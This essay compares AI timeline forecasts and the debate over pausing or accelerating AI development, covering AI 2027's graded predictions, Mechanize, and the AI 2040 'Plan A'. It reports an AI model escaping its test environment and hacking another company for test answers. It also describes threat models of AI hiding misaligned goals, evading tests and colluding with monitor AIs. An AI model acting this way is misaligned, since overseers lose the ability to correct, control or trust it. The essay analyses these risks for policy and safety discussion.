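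| Before any of it happens | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Early 2024: a better model that can use a screen, mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| Mid-2024: a popular general-purpose agent | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Early 2025: a larger model that plays some video games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| Mid-2025: millions treat AI as a co-worker, and it roughly doubles AI researchers' productivity | 90% | 75% | 30% |
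| Early 2026: AI does nearly all AI research while people watch | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| Mid-2026: superintelligence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kokotajlo has since judged that the world reached roughly the fourth stage, a few months late. By Erdil's earlier numbers, reaching that stage implied a 30% chance of AGI by 2027, yet he now gives 10 to 20% for superhuman AI before 2029. These forecasts may still be consistent, because he may not agree that the world has reached that stage, and some definitions of AGI require less than superhuman AI. The participants warned at the time that the stages were too vague to judge properly.

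Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% also depended on the fifth stage meaning AI that could do all the work of running an AI company, which he thought would almost certainly be AGI already. If the AI could automate only the research, he would raise his forecast a little or not at all. Kokotajlo thinks automated research would soon lead to everything else, so even if a Superhuman AI Researcher appeared in 2027, the two could still disagree about when AI will do other remote jobs.

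After a dinner with Erdil, Kokotajlo suggested a plainer test. He is a philosopher who doesn't code, but he had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He asked when AI assistants could replace engineers in carrying out most of these ideas, while he designed the experiments and interpreted the results. He thought this would probably happen within 4 years, and he understood Erdil to think it probably wouldn't happen within 15. They would bet no money but would change their views according to the outcome.

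The four years end in November 2027. Coding agents already write most of Anthropic's code, so Kokotajlo's prediction looks likely to come true about a year early, although he would have to decide what counts as most of his ideas. But a person still chooses the experiments in this test, so it provides little evidence about research judgement. Current models are weakest in that area, and the remaining disagreement largely depends on it.

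### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027 contains enough numerical predictions for its authors to check its pace. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the scenario's predictions with what had happened by the end of 2025. It scores the pace of progress, with 100% meaning exactly as fast as in the scenario.

They concluded in February that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised this to 75% in July after more data came in. The August update gave a range of 70 to 90%. Individual results varied widely:

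- The scenario had models solving 85% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by mid-2025, up from 72%. The best model reached 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- A leading company's valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of the faulty graph that the forecasters had published with it.
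- AI sped up software research less than predicted, mainly because the forecasters now think it was giving less help at the start.

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they reported a lower figure than they could have. They averaged over categories because they thought that was more informative. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, or a median of 84%. They also judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on schedule. In mid-2025, for example, agents for everyday errands attracted few users while coding agents took off, as the scenario had predicted.

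*AI 2027* describes a takeoff that starts with automated coding at the beginning of 2027 and reaches superintelligence at the end of the year. Slower progress since April 2025 delays both dates.

| Pace compared with the scenario | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

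In February Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a further delay because they thought companies' compute and staff would grow more slowly. Their model then put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

This is a good result for a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast, but its predictions for 2025 were the less controversial part. They mostly extended trends in benchmarks, revenue and chips, which even people who doubted a takeoff could have expected to continue. The scenario's distinctive claim is that AI research will then speed up enormously. Anthropic's acceleration is the first substantial evidence on that claim. Lifland and colleagues estimate that it is ahead of the scenario, even though most other measures are behind.

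### Flight bookings and the wider record

Erdil's forecast that AI would be able to book a flight by the end of 2025 was about right. OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT agent in July 2025 included an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia. A company's demonstration doesn't establish that the agent was reliable, and few people used it. Erdil had said the milestone would mean little, and it didn't lead to AI replacing travel agents.

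Cotra instead took the slow arrival of such products as some evidence for longer timelines. She had expected a usable personal assistant before AI could do programming tasks that take an hour, but the programming came first. Kokotajlo disagreed, because he had never expected widely useful assistants to arrive more than a year or two before superintelligence.

Most forecasters expected slower AI progress than occurred during this period. Todd compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and their predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate for the next six to eighteen.

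The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand published AI researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem as important as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had also predicted that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, in 2030, and models had already reached 94% by September 2026.

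Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underrated small gains on hard benchmarks, where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

There were exceptions. In another survey, forecasters predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the result was 81%. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. He rates *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, which supports its authors' view of how quickly AI gains abilities. But his list consists mostly of benchmarks and revenue, which don't measure much of what Erdil's forecast of full automation depends on.

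### What each side expects in 2027

Kokotajlo and Erdil ended their conversation in November 2026 with predictions for the next year. The table also includes predictions from the AI Futures Project's latest update.

| Forecaster | Prediction for 2027 | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI fully automates AI research | Slightly more likely than not |
| Lifland and colleagues | A Superhuman AI Researcher arrives | Likely |
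| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Erdil | AI can beat any video game on Steam | He expects it |
| Erdil | AI can control robots that do simple tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed | He expects it |

Patel writes that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year". Kokotajlo himself was more cautious, saying that even the automation of AI research might not come until 2028 or 2029.

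Outsiders could check Erdil's predictions fairly easily by giving an agent a set of games or timing a robot as it does a basket of washing. A Superhuman AI Researcher would be harder to recognise, because the definition depends on which researchers a company would rather keep, and the company might use the system only internally for months. Kokotajlo would presumably accept Erdil's predictions too, so if they come true, they won't favour either man's dates.

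In 2023, Cotra asked Erdil to imagine an AI trained on several genres of video game, but not first-person shooters, that became decent at one after about an hour of play. Erdil said that seeing this by 2025 would move him substantially towards Cotra's view. He now expects AI to beat any game on Steam within about a year, but his median forecast for full automation is still 2040.

If he is confident that the evidence is coming, his forecast should already reflect most of it. Perhaps it does, which would partly explain why he moved from 2045 to 2040. He may also have decided that skill at games is weaker evidence about ordinary jobs than he once thought. Or he may expect AI to beat each game after a lot of practice, which would be a much smaller achievement than learning an unfamiliar game in an hour.

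## Why do people who both expect full automation give opposite advice about slowing down?

Besiroglu told the New York Times that Mechanize wanted a fully automated economy "as fast as possible", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'*. On 1 December 2026, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) recommended nearly the opposite, a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. Their different forecasts explain part of the disagreement, because a pause in 2026 makes more sense if superintelligence might arrive in 2027 than if it is decades away. But Mechanize's founders hardly mention dates when they argue for speed, and much of the AI 2027 authors' case for a slowdown would still apply if AI arrived later.

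### The case for speeding up

When Mechanize launched, it said that automating all labour could bring vast wealth, higher living standards and new kinds of goods. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) adds that AI could develop cures that greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people alive today. It might also end chronic pain and let people improve their own minds and moods. If this is right, each year of delay means that more people die before the cures arrive.

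Most of the essay argues that full automation is coming whatever anyone decides. Each invention depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, someone usually makes the next one soon. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell's and Elisha Gray's lawyers filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. By the founders' estimate, the computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later. Societies that had no contact also developed similar technology. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, currency, cities on a grid and a professional army, as Spain did.

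The founders think governments can hold back a technology only when it has a good substitute. Countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, so many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within about five years. Human cloning is the best counterexample, but the founders give it little weight because it would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage.

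They then argue that AI that only helps workers can't substitute for AI that replaces them. A person with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Companies and countries that use AI to replace workers will pull ahead, so a company that refuses to build it leaves the work to someone else.

This is a good argument that somebody will eventually automate most work. It is weaker on when this will happen and who will control the result, both of which can matter a great deal. The Aztecs and the Spanish had developed many of the same things, but the Spanish had better ships and weapons when they met, and the Aztec empire fell within two years. Nuclear weapons also fit the argument less well than the founders suggest, since only nine countries have them eighty years after the first bomb. Barnett and colleagues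 themselves say that delaying or regulating a powerful technology may be possible, and most of the AI 2027 authors' proposals require no more than that.

Critics have attacked both parts of the essay's argument. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago rejects the claim that technology follows a fixed course. He thinks people can speed up safer or more useful technologies relative to dangerous ones, an approach called differential technology development. *Water Above the Ocean* largely agrees that technology shapes society, but objects that the essay gives no evidence that a highly automated world would be good. That criticism is fair, because the essay is mostly about inevitability, has only two short paragraphs on benefits, and never discusses AI that acts against people's interests.

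Erdil and Besiroglu also discussed with Patel in April 2025 whether anyone can predictably influence the future. This is separate from whether people can change the course of history at all, since they might change it without knowing whether the change will help. Such doubts are a reason to distrust both detailed plans for the 2030s and confident claims that speeding up AI will make the future better, though nearer benefits, such as cures for people alive now, are easier to foresee.

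### The reaction to Mechanize

Mechanize's launch angered many people who worry about AI risk. Open Philanthropy, which funds much of the research on that risk, had funded Epoch, and Epoch had raised money and recruited staff among effective altruists, many of whom share the concern. Now three Epoch researchers were leaving to speed up the technology these people feared. Some asked whether donors should get unspent money back, and whether Mechanize would have to pay to use Epoch's benchmarks. Epoch publicly wished the founders well, which some saw as an endorsement.

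Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, replied that he had helped start the institute to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and that the evidence had made him more sceptical of the risks. On balance he favoured faster development so that people could benefit sooner. He worried about concentrated power and about people gradually losing influence, but not much about a violent AI takeover. He stressed these were his own views and that his staff held many others. Defenders of the founders added that Barnett in particular had been open about his disagreements with the AI safety community, and that they had seen no evidence of a broken promise.

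The more important question is whether Mechanize makes AI more dangerous. One of its investors said that AI for ordinary work was much less worrying than the "geniuses in a data center" that leading AI companies wanted to build. But critics doubted that anyone could automate the whole economy without also helping to build superhuman AI researchers. Mechanize's first products are evidence for the critics' view, because they helped AI companies train coding agents, and the takeoff in *AI 2027* begins with automated coding. The founders may be right that most of AI's value will come from ordinary jobs, but they don't control how their customers use better coding agents.

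If a fast takeoff is unlikely, this matters less. Better agents would then mostly bring useful products sooner, and society would have years to adapt. Someone who shares the founders' view of the risks could consistently see Mechanize as a public service. The founders' main answer to their critics is that others will build the same technology anyway. That would limit the harm Mechanize could do, but also the good, since the company could claim credit only for making the technology arrive sooner.

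### Why the scenario authors want more time

Patel introduced Kokotajlo in November 2026 as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him. His claim, as he told Patel, is that people will probably lose control to misaligned AI unless AI companies slow down substantially. (An AI is misaligned if it has goals that its developers did not intend.)

In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, he explained why he thinks this problem needs years. Developers normally make a product safe by watching it fail and fixing what went wrong. This doesn't work well for an AI that is clever enough to understand its situation, because it might realise that its goals differ from its developers' and hide this until they can no longer stop it. Tests would then miss the most dangerous failures.

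Kokotajlo also expects that, on the way to superintelligence, developers may try several new approaches to building AI, each with several training runs, and will sometimes have to stop a run and start again with a different design. If five such restarts took six months each, they would add two and a half years. Safety measures may also slow down training itself. He thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed.

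He supports the general worry with an incident at OpenAI. A model used previously unknown security flaws to escape from its test environment and hacked another company to look for the answers to its test. This shows that a model can cause serious harm by pursuing a goal in a way nobody wanted. But people discovered it, so it isn't an example of the hidden failures Kokotajlo fears most.

Loss of control is the biggest of Kokotajlo's five worries. The others are a few companies or leaders gaining enormous power, war between the United States and China, the loss of almost all jobs, and terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He and the Mechanize founders both expect almost all jobs to disappear. Kokotajlo fears that governments will care less about citizens whose work they don't need, while the founders, in their essay, treat the end of human labour mainly as a source of wealth and say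 little about who would receive it.

Yet Kokotajlo told Rodriguez, the interviewer, that the world would be much better off if AI companies automated their own jobs last. Erdil and Barnett predicted roughly that order, so part of Kokotajlo's alarm comes from thinking that their prediction is wrong.

### AI 2040: Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents its recommendation as a scenario in which a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the proposal as essentially an arms control deal, in which the United States and China regulate AI together so that neither has to worry about the other racing ahead.

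Kokotajlo describes four principles:

1. Governments ban intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research, so AI improves at something closer to its historical pace.
2. AI companies publish what happens in their research data centres, including how they train their models and what values they try to give them. Data centres that serve customers stay private.
3. Several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability, so no one project gains an overwhelming lead.
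4. Either side can undo the growth in computing power if the deal breaks down.

The last principle addresses a danger created by the deal itself. Chips would continue to accumulate during the slowdown, so if the two countries started racing again, they might have 10 or 100 times as much computing power as before, and the race would be even faster than the one they had avoided. Plan A therefore lets each country destroy the other's new data centres. These would either have a remote switch or be built where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada.

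The scenario would not feel slow to the people living through it.

| Time | Events in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2028 or 2029 | An American president decides to seek a deal with China |
| 2032–2033 | Economic growth reaches about 85% a year |
| Mid-2030s | AI outperforms top human experts, and the countries pause there |
| 2036–2037 | Only 8% of Americans still have jobs, and a "citizens' dividend" gives everyone an income |
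| 2040 | Superintelligence arrives |

World output grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, or about 7.6 doublings. The countries in the deal use tradable permits for computing power to limit growth to one doubling a year.

During the pause, companies use the expert-level AI to work on alignment. They first have independently trained AIs monitor one another while testers try to break these defences. They then try to build AI that is honest and cooperative, though they can't yet guarantee that it will be so in every situation. Huge numbers of these AIs look for ways to make a superintelligence safe. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could do this in a decade, but thinks a billion trustworthy AIs working at 100 times human speed might manage it in a few years. If they fail, the pause continues.

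This step is the weakest part of the technical plan, because companies have to recognise trustworthy AIs before they have solved alignment. If an AI can hide its goals from people, it may also be able to sabotage alignment research or conspire with the AIs that are supposed to monitor it. The extra years would give researchers more chances to catch this but wouldn't remove the problem.

A deal to slow down AI would be easier to enforce because, according to Kokotajlo, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. Equipment to monitor them would cost several billion dollars at first and add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. He thinks a secret project with smuggled chips would fall behind the open ones. This depends on AI research needing a lot of chips, which is also Erdil's main reason for doubting a software-only takeoff.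 If better software could make up for a shortage of chips, as it would in the fastest takeoffs, the 1% outside those data centres would be more dangerous and the deal harder to enforce.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle than inspection. One reader of *AI 2040* objected that most politicians don't connect AI policy with China policy, and that the plan needs them to do so by 2028. The reader also thought a government frightened enough to sign such a deal would probably take over the AI companies, which the United States might do under the Defense Production Act.

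The scenario authors are not very optimistic either. They give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo still sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe if it does. Together these figures give only a 4 to 17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

### Pausing before there is a deal

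By December 2026 the scenario authors wanted to act without waiting for an agreement. Lifland recommends an early pause, partly to gain time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiators would then aim for Plan A or a stricter agreement that he calls Plan S. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out the stricter version, with draft treaty text and a staged introduction. The treaty would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers could build it safely.

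If China refused every deal and was determined to race, Lifland would switch to Plan B. American companies would resume work, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead, while the government tried to slow China down. Lifland wants a deal because he thinks a safe slowdown has to last many years, and America's lead over China is much shorter. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the transition should take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

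Kokotajlo doubts that China would simply overtake a paused America, because he thinks Chinese companies make much of their progress by building on American work and would slow down too. He now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. China's reliance on American work would reduce how much of its lead America lost in a short pause. The argument is less convincing for a long pause, because Chinese companies would have the time and a reason to do more of the research themselves.

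The scenario authors don't all favour the same kind of pause. Alexander wrote a post against unilateral pauses, in which one company stops and hopes that others follow. Geoffrey Irving replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. He prefers a pause that ends if nobody else joins, with researchers working on safety or products in the meantime. Kokotajlo has warned against leaving the decision until the last moment. In the happier ending of *AI 2027*, developers pause on their own just in time, but he told Rodriguez in 2025 that this was a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for.

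For comparison, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed on 30 November 2026 that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lifland estimated how much several measures of this kind would delay AI.

| Measure | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
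| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The second delay is longer because a company has to wait again for each new generation of models. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, without stopping other research, would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates that delay. All these figures come from the same simulation as his forecasts, so they are very uncertain. But even the longest is about 4% of the ten years in Plan A.

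Lifland supports the waiting period and would make it longer. He also wants to limit how much computing power companies may use for research. Kokotajlo gives the example of a rule requiring companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. Such a limit could suit some of the Mechanize founders' aims, since it would make more chips available for ordinary work while slowing AI research.

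### What Erdil and Kokotajlo said in November 2026

Erdil told Patel that it was too early to pause. Patel's subtitle for the episode gives one argument for waiting: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause that few voters or politicians understood might collapse as soon as it became expensive, and another might then be harder to get. Erdil's low odds for an intelligence explosion before 2029 also support waiting, since a pause until then would most likely prevent nothing in those years.

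The evidence that would persuade people to slow down may arrive very late. If AI research speeds up as sharply as Kokotajlo expects, governments might have only months to respond after seeing the danger, and negotiating a treaty with China would take longer. Waiting is much safer if the takeoff is slow. Erdil's position in 2026, that it is too early to pause, also leaves room for a pause later, so it is milder than the advice to automate everything as fast as possible.

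Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that hostility towards China is dangerous. Kokotajlo had told 80,000 Hours that people at AI companies talk about building superintelligence before China and then "beating" it, but that it isn't clear what this would involve. In his view, superintelligence lacks the kind of strong norm that discourages countries from using nuclear weapons, and a country that expects its rival to gain that much power has reason to race, steal the technology or attack first. Erdil can accept this argument without expecting superintelligence soon, because good relations take years to build and would be useful whether or not it arrives soon.

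They also discussed denial, both of how good AI already is and of what it might lead to, and agreed that nobody has an adequate plan. Plan A is an attempt to provide one, but in summarizing their agreement, Patel didn't say that Erdil supports Plan A specifically.

Their other main disagreement was about how AI would treat people once it greatly outnumbered them and was much smarter. Patel asked whether superintelligence would be more like descendants or invaders. Parents expect their children to take over the world one day and to hold somewhat different values, and few regard this as a defeat, as they would losing their country to invaders. AI resembles descendants in that people create it and train it largely on human writing. It would resemble invaders if it took power by force or deception and had no concern for the people it replaced.

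Both men accept that current models mostly seem nice, but they disagree about how relevant this is to later ones. Good behaviour is weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned AI is also likely to behave well. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and an aligned AI always behaves well in tests. If a misaligned AI would behave well only 10% of the time, good behaviour reduces the chance of misalignment from 50% to 9%. If it would behave well 90% of the time, the chance falls only to 47%.

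Today's models are probably not very good at hiding long-term plans, so their good behaviour is some evidence about what they are like, and about what their successors will be like if companies keep training them in similar ways. But Kokotajlo expects training methods and the ability to deceive to change before superintelligence, which would make the evidence much weaker. The incident at OpenAI also suggests that a model can be pleasant to talk to and still ignore important limits while trying to complete a task.

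*Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that in 2025 Barnett and Erdil both criticised the "utopia-or-extinction" thinking common in discussions of alignment. If most outcomes are somewhere in between, people might be able to live with a slightly misaligned AI and correct it, as they do with flawed governments and companies. Kokotajlo fears that nobody could correct a superintelligence.

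### If both sides agreed on the date

If everyone accepted Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation, the two sides would have little to argue about in the near future. In Plan A, AI outperforms top human experts by the mid-2030s, so even under Kokotajlo's deliberate slowdown, AI would automate remote work several years before Erdil expects it to without a slowdown. The scenario authors might be content with AI progress at the speed Erdil predicts, as long as it did not suddenly accelerate at the end.

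If everyone instead expected AI to match people in 2027, they would also disagree less about the takeoff, because even Besiroglu would then think a software-only singularity was quite likely. The founders could no longer defend their company by saying that superintelligence is far away, but they could still argue that the benefits are worth the risk.

Whether that is true depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose full automation would immediately prevent all of these deaths, which is a generous assumption in the founders' favor. A ten-year delay would mean that 7.5% of the people now alive die. If an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, the delay saves lives on average when it reduces the chance of catastrophe by more than 7.5 percentage points.

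Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI in a race, and puts the risk of catastrophe under Plan A at 15%. These aren't quite the same event, but if they were, the plan would reduce the risk by at least 35 percentage points and easily justify the delay. By the same calculation, which doesn't depend on the date of full automation, someone who thinks a race has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe should reject a ten-year delay even if it removed the risk completely.

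It can also separate Erdil's doubts about a takeoff from his views on alignment. On the same assumptions, a three-year pause would lead to the deaths of about 2.25% of people. The middle of Erdil's range for the chance of an intelligence explosion in that time is 15%. If half of such explosions end in catastrophe, as Kokotajlo might say, the risk of catastrophe is 7.5%, and a pause would be worthwhile if it permanently removed just under a third of that risk. So a low probability of a fast takeoff isn't enough to justify carrying on. Erdil also has to think that an explosion would probably go well, or that a pause now would mostly postpone the danger.

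The calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for caution, and the wealth that people would miss during a delay, which would weaken it. It probably also overstates the harm from Plan A, because expert-level AI could discover many of the cures during the pause.

The value of AI successors is harder to include. Some people would not count an AI takeover as a catastrophe if the AI treated people well or built a civilisation worth having for its own sake. One critic of the April 2025 interview thought Erdil and Besiroglu sounded happy for AI to end up with control of nearly all resources. Someone with that attitude will accept a much higher chance of a takeover than Kokotajlo would, even if they agree on every forecast. But people might not fare well in such a world. Owners of land and capital whose work is worthless have little to offer in trade, so a more powerful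 group may find it easier to take what they own.

They would still disagree about what policy can achieve. The founders compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Kokotajlo agrees that superintelligence will probably come, and Plan A ends with it. But he claims that ten more years could change what kind of superintelligence it is and who controls it. The founders' history of inventions provides little evidence about this, because the telephone and the jet engine had no goals of their own that people could get wrong.
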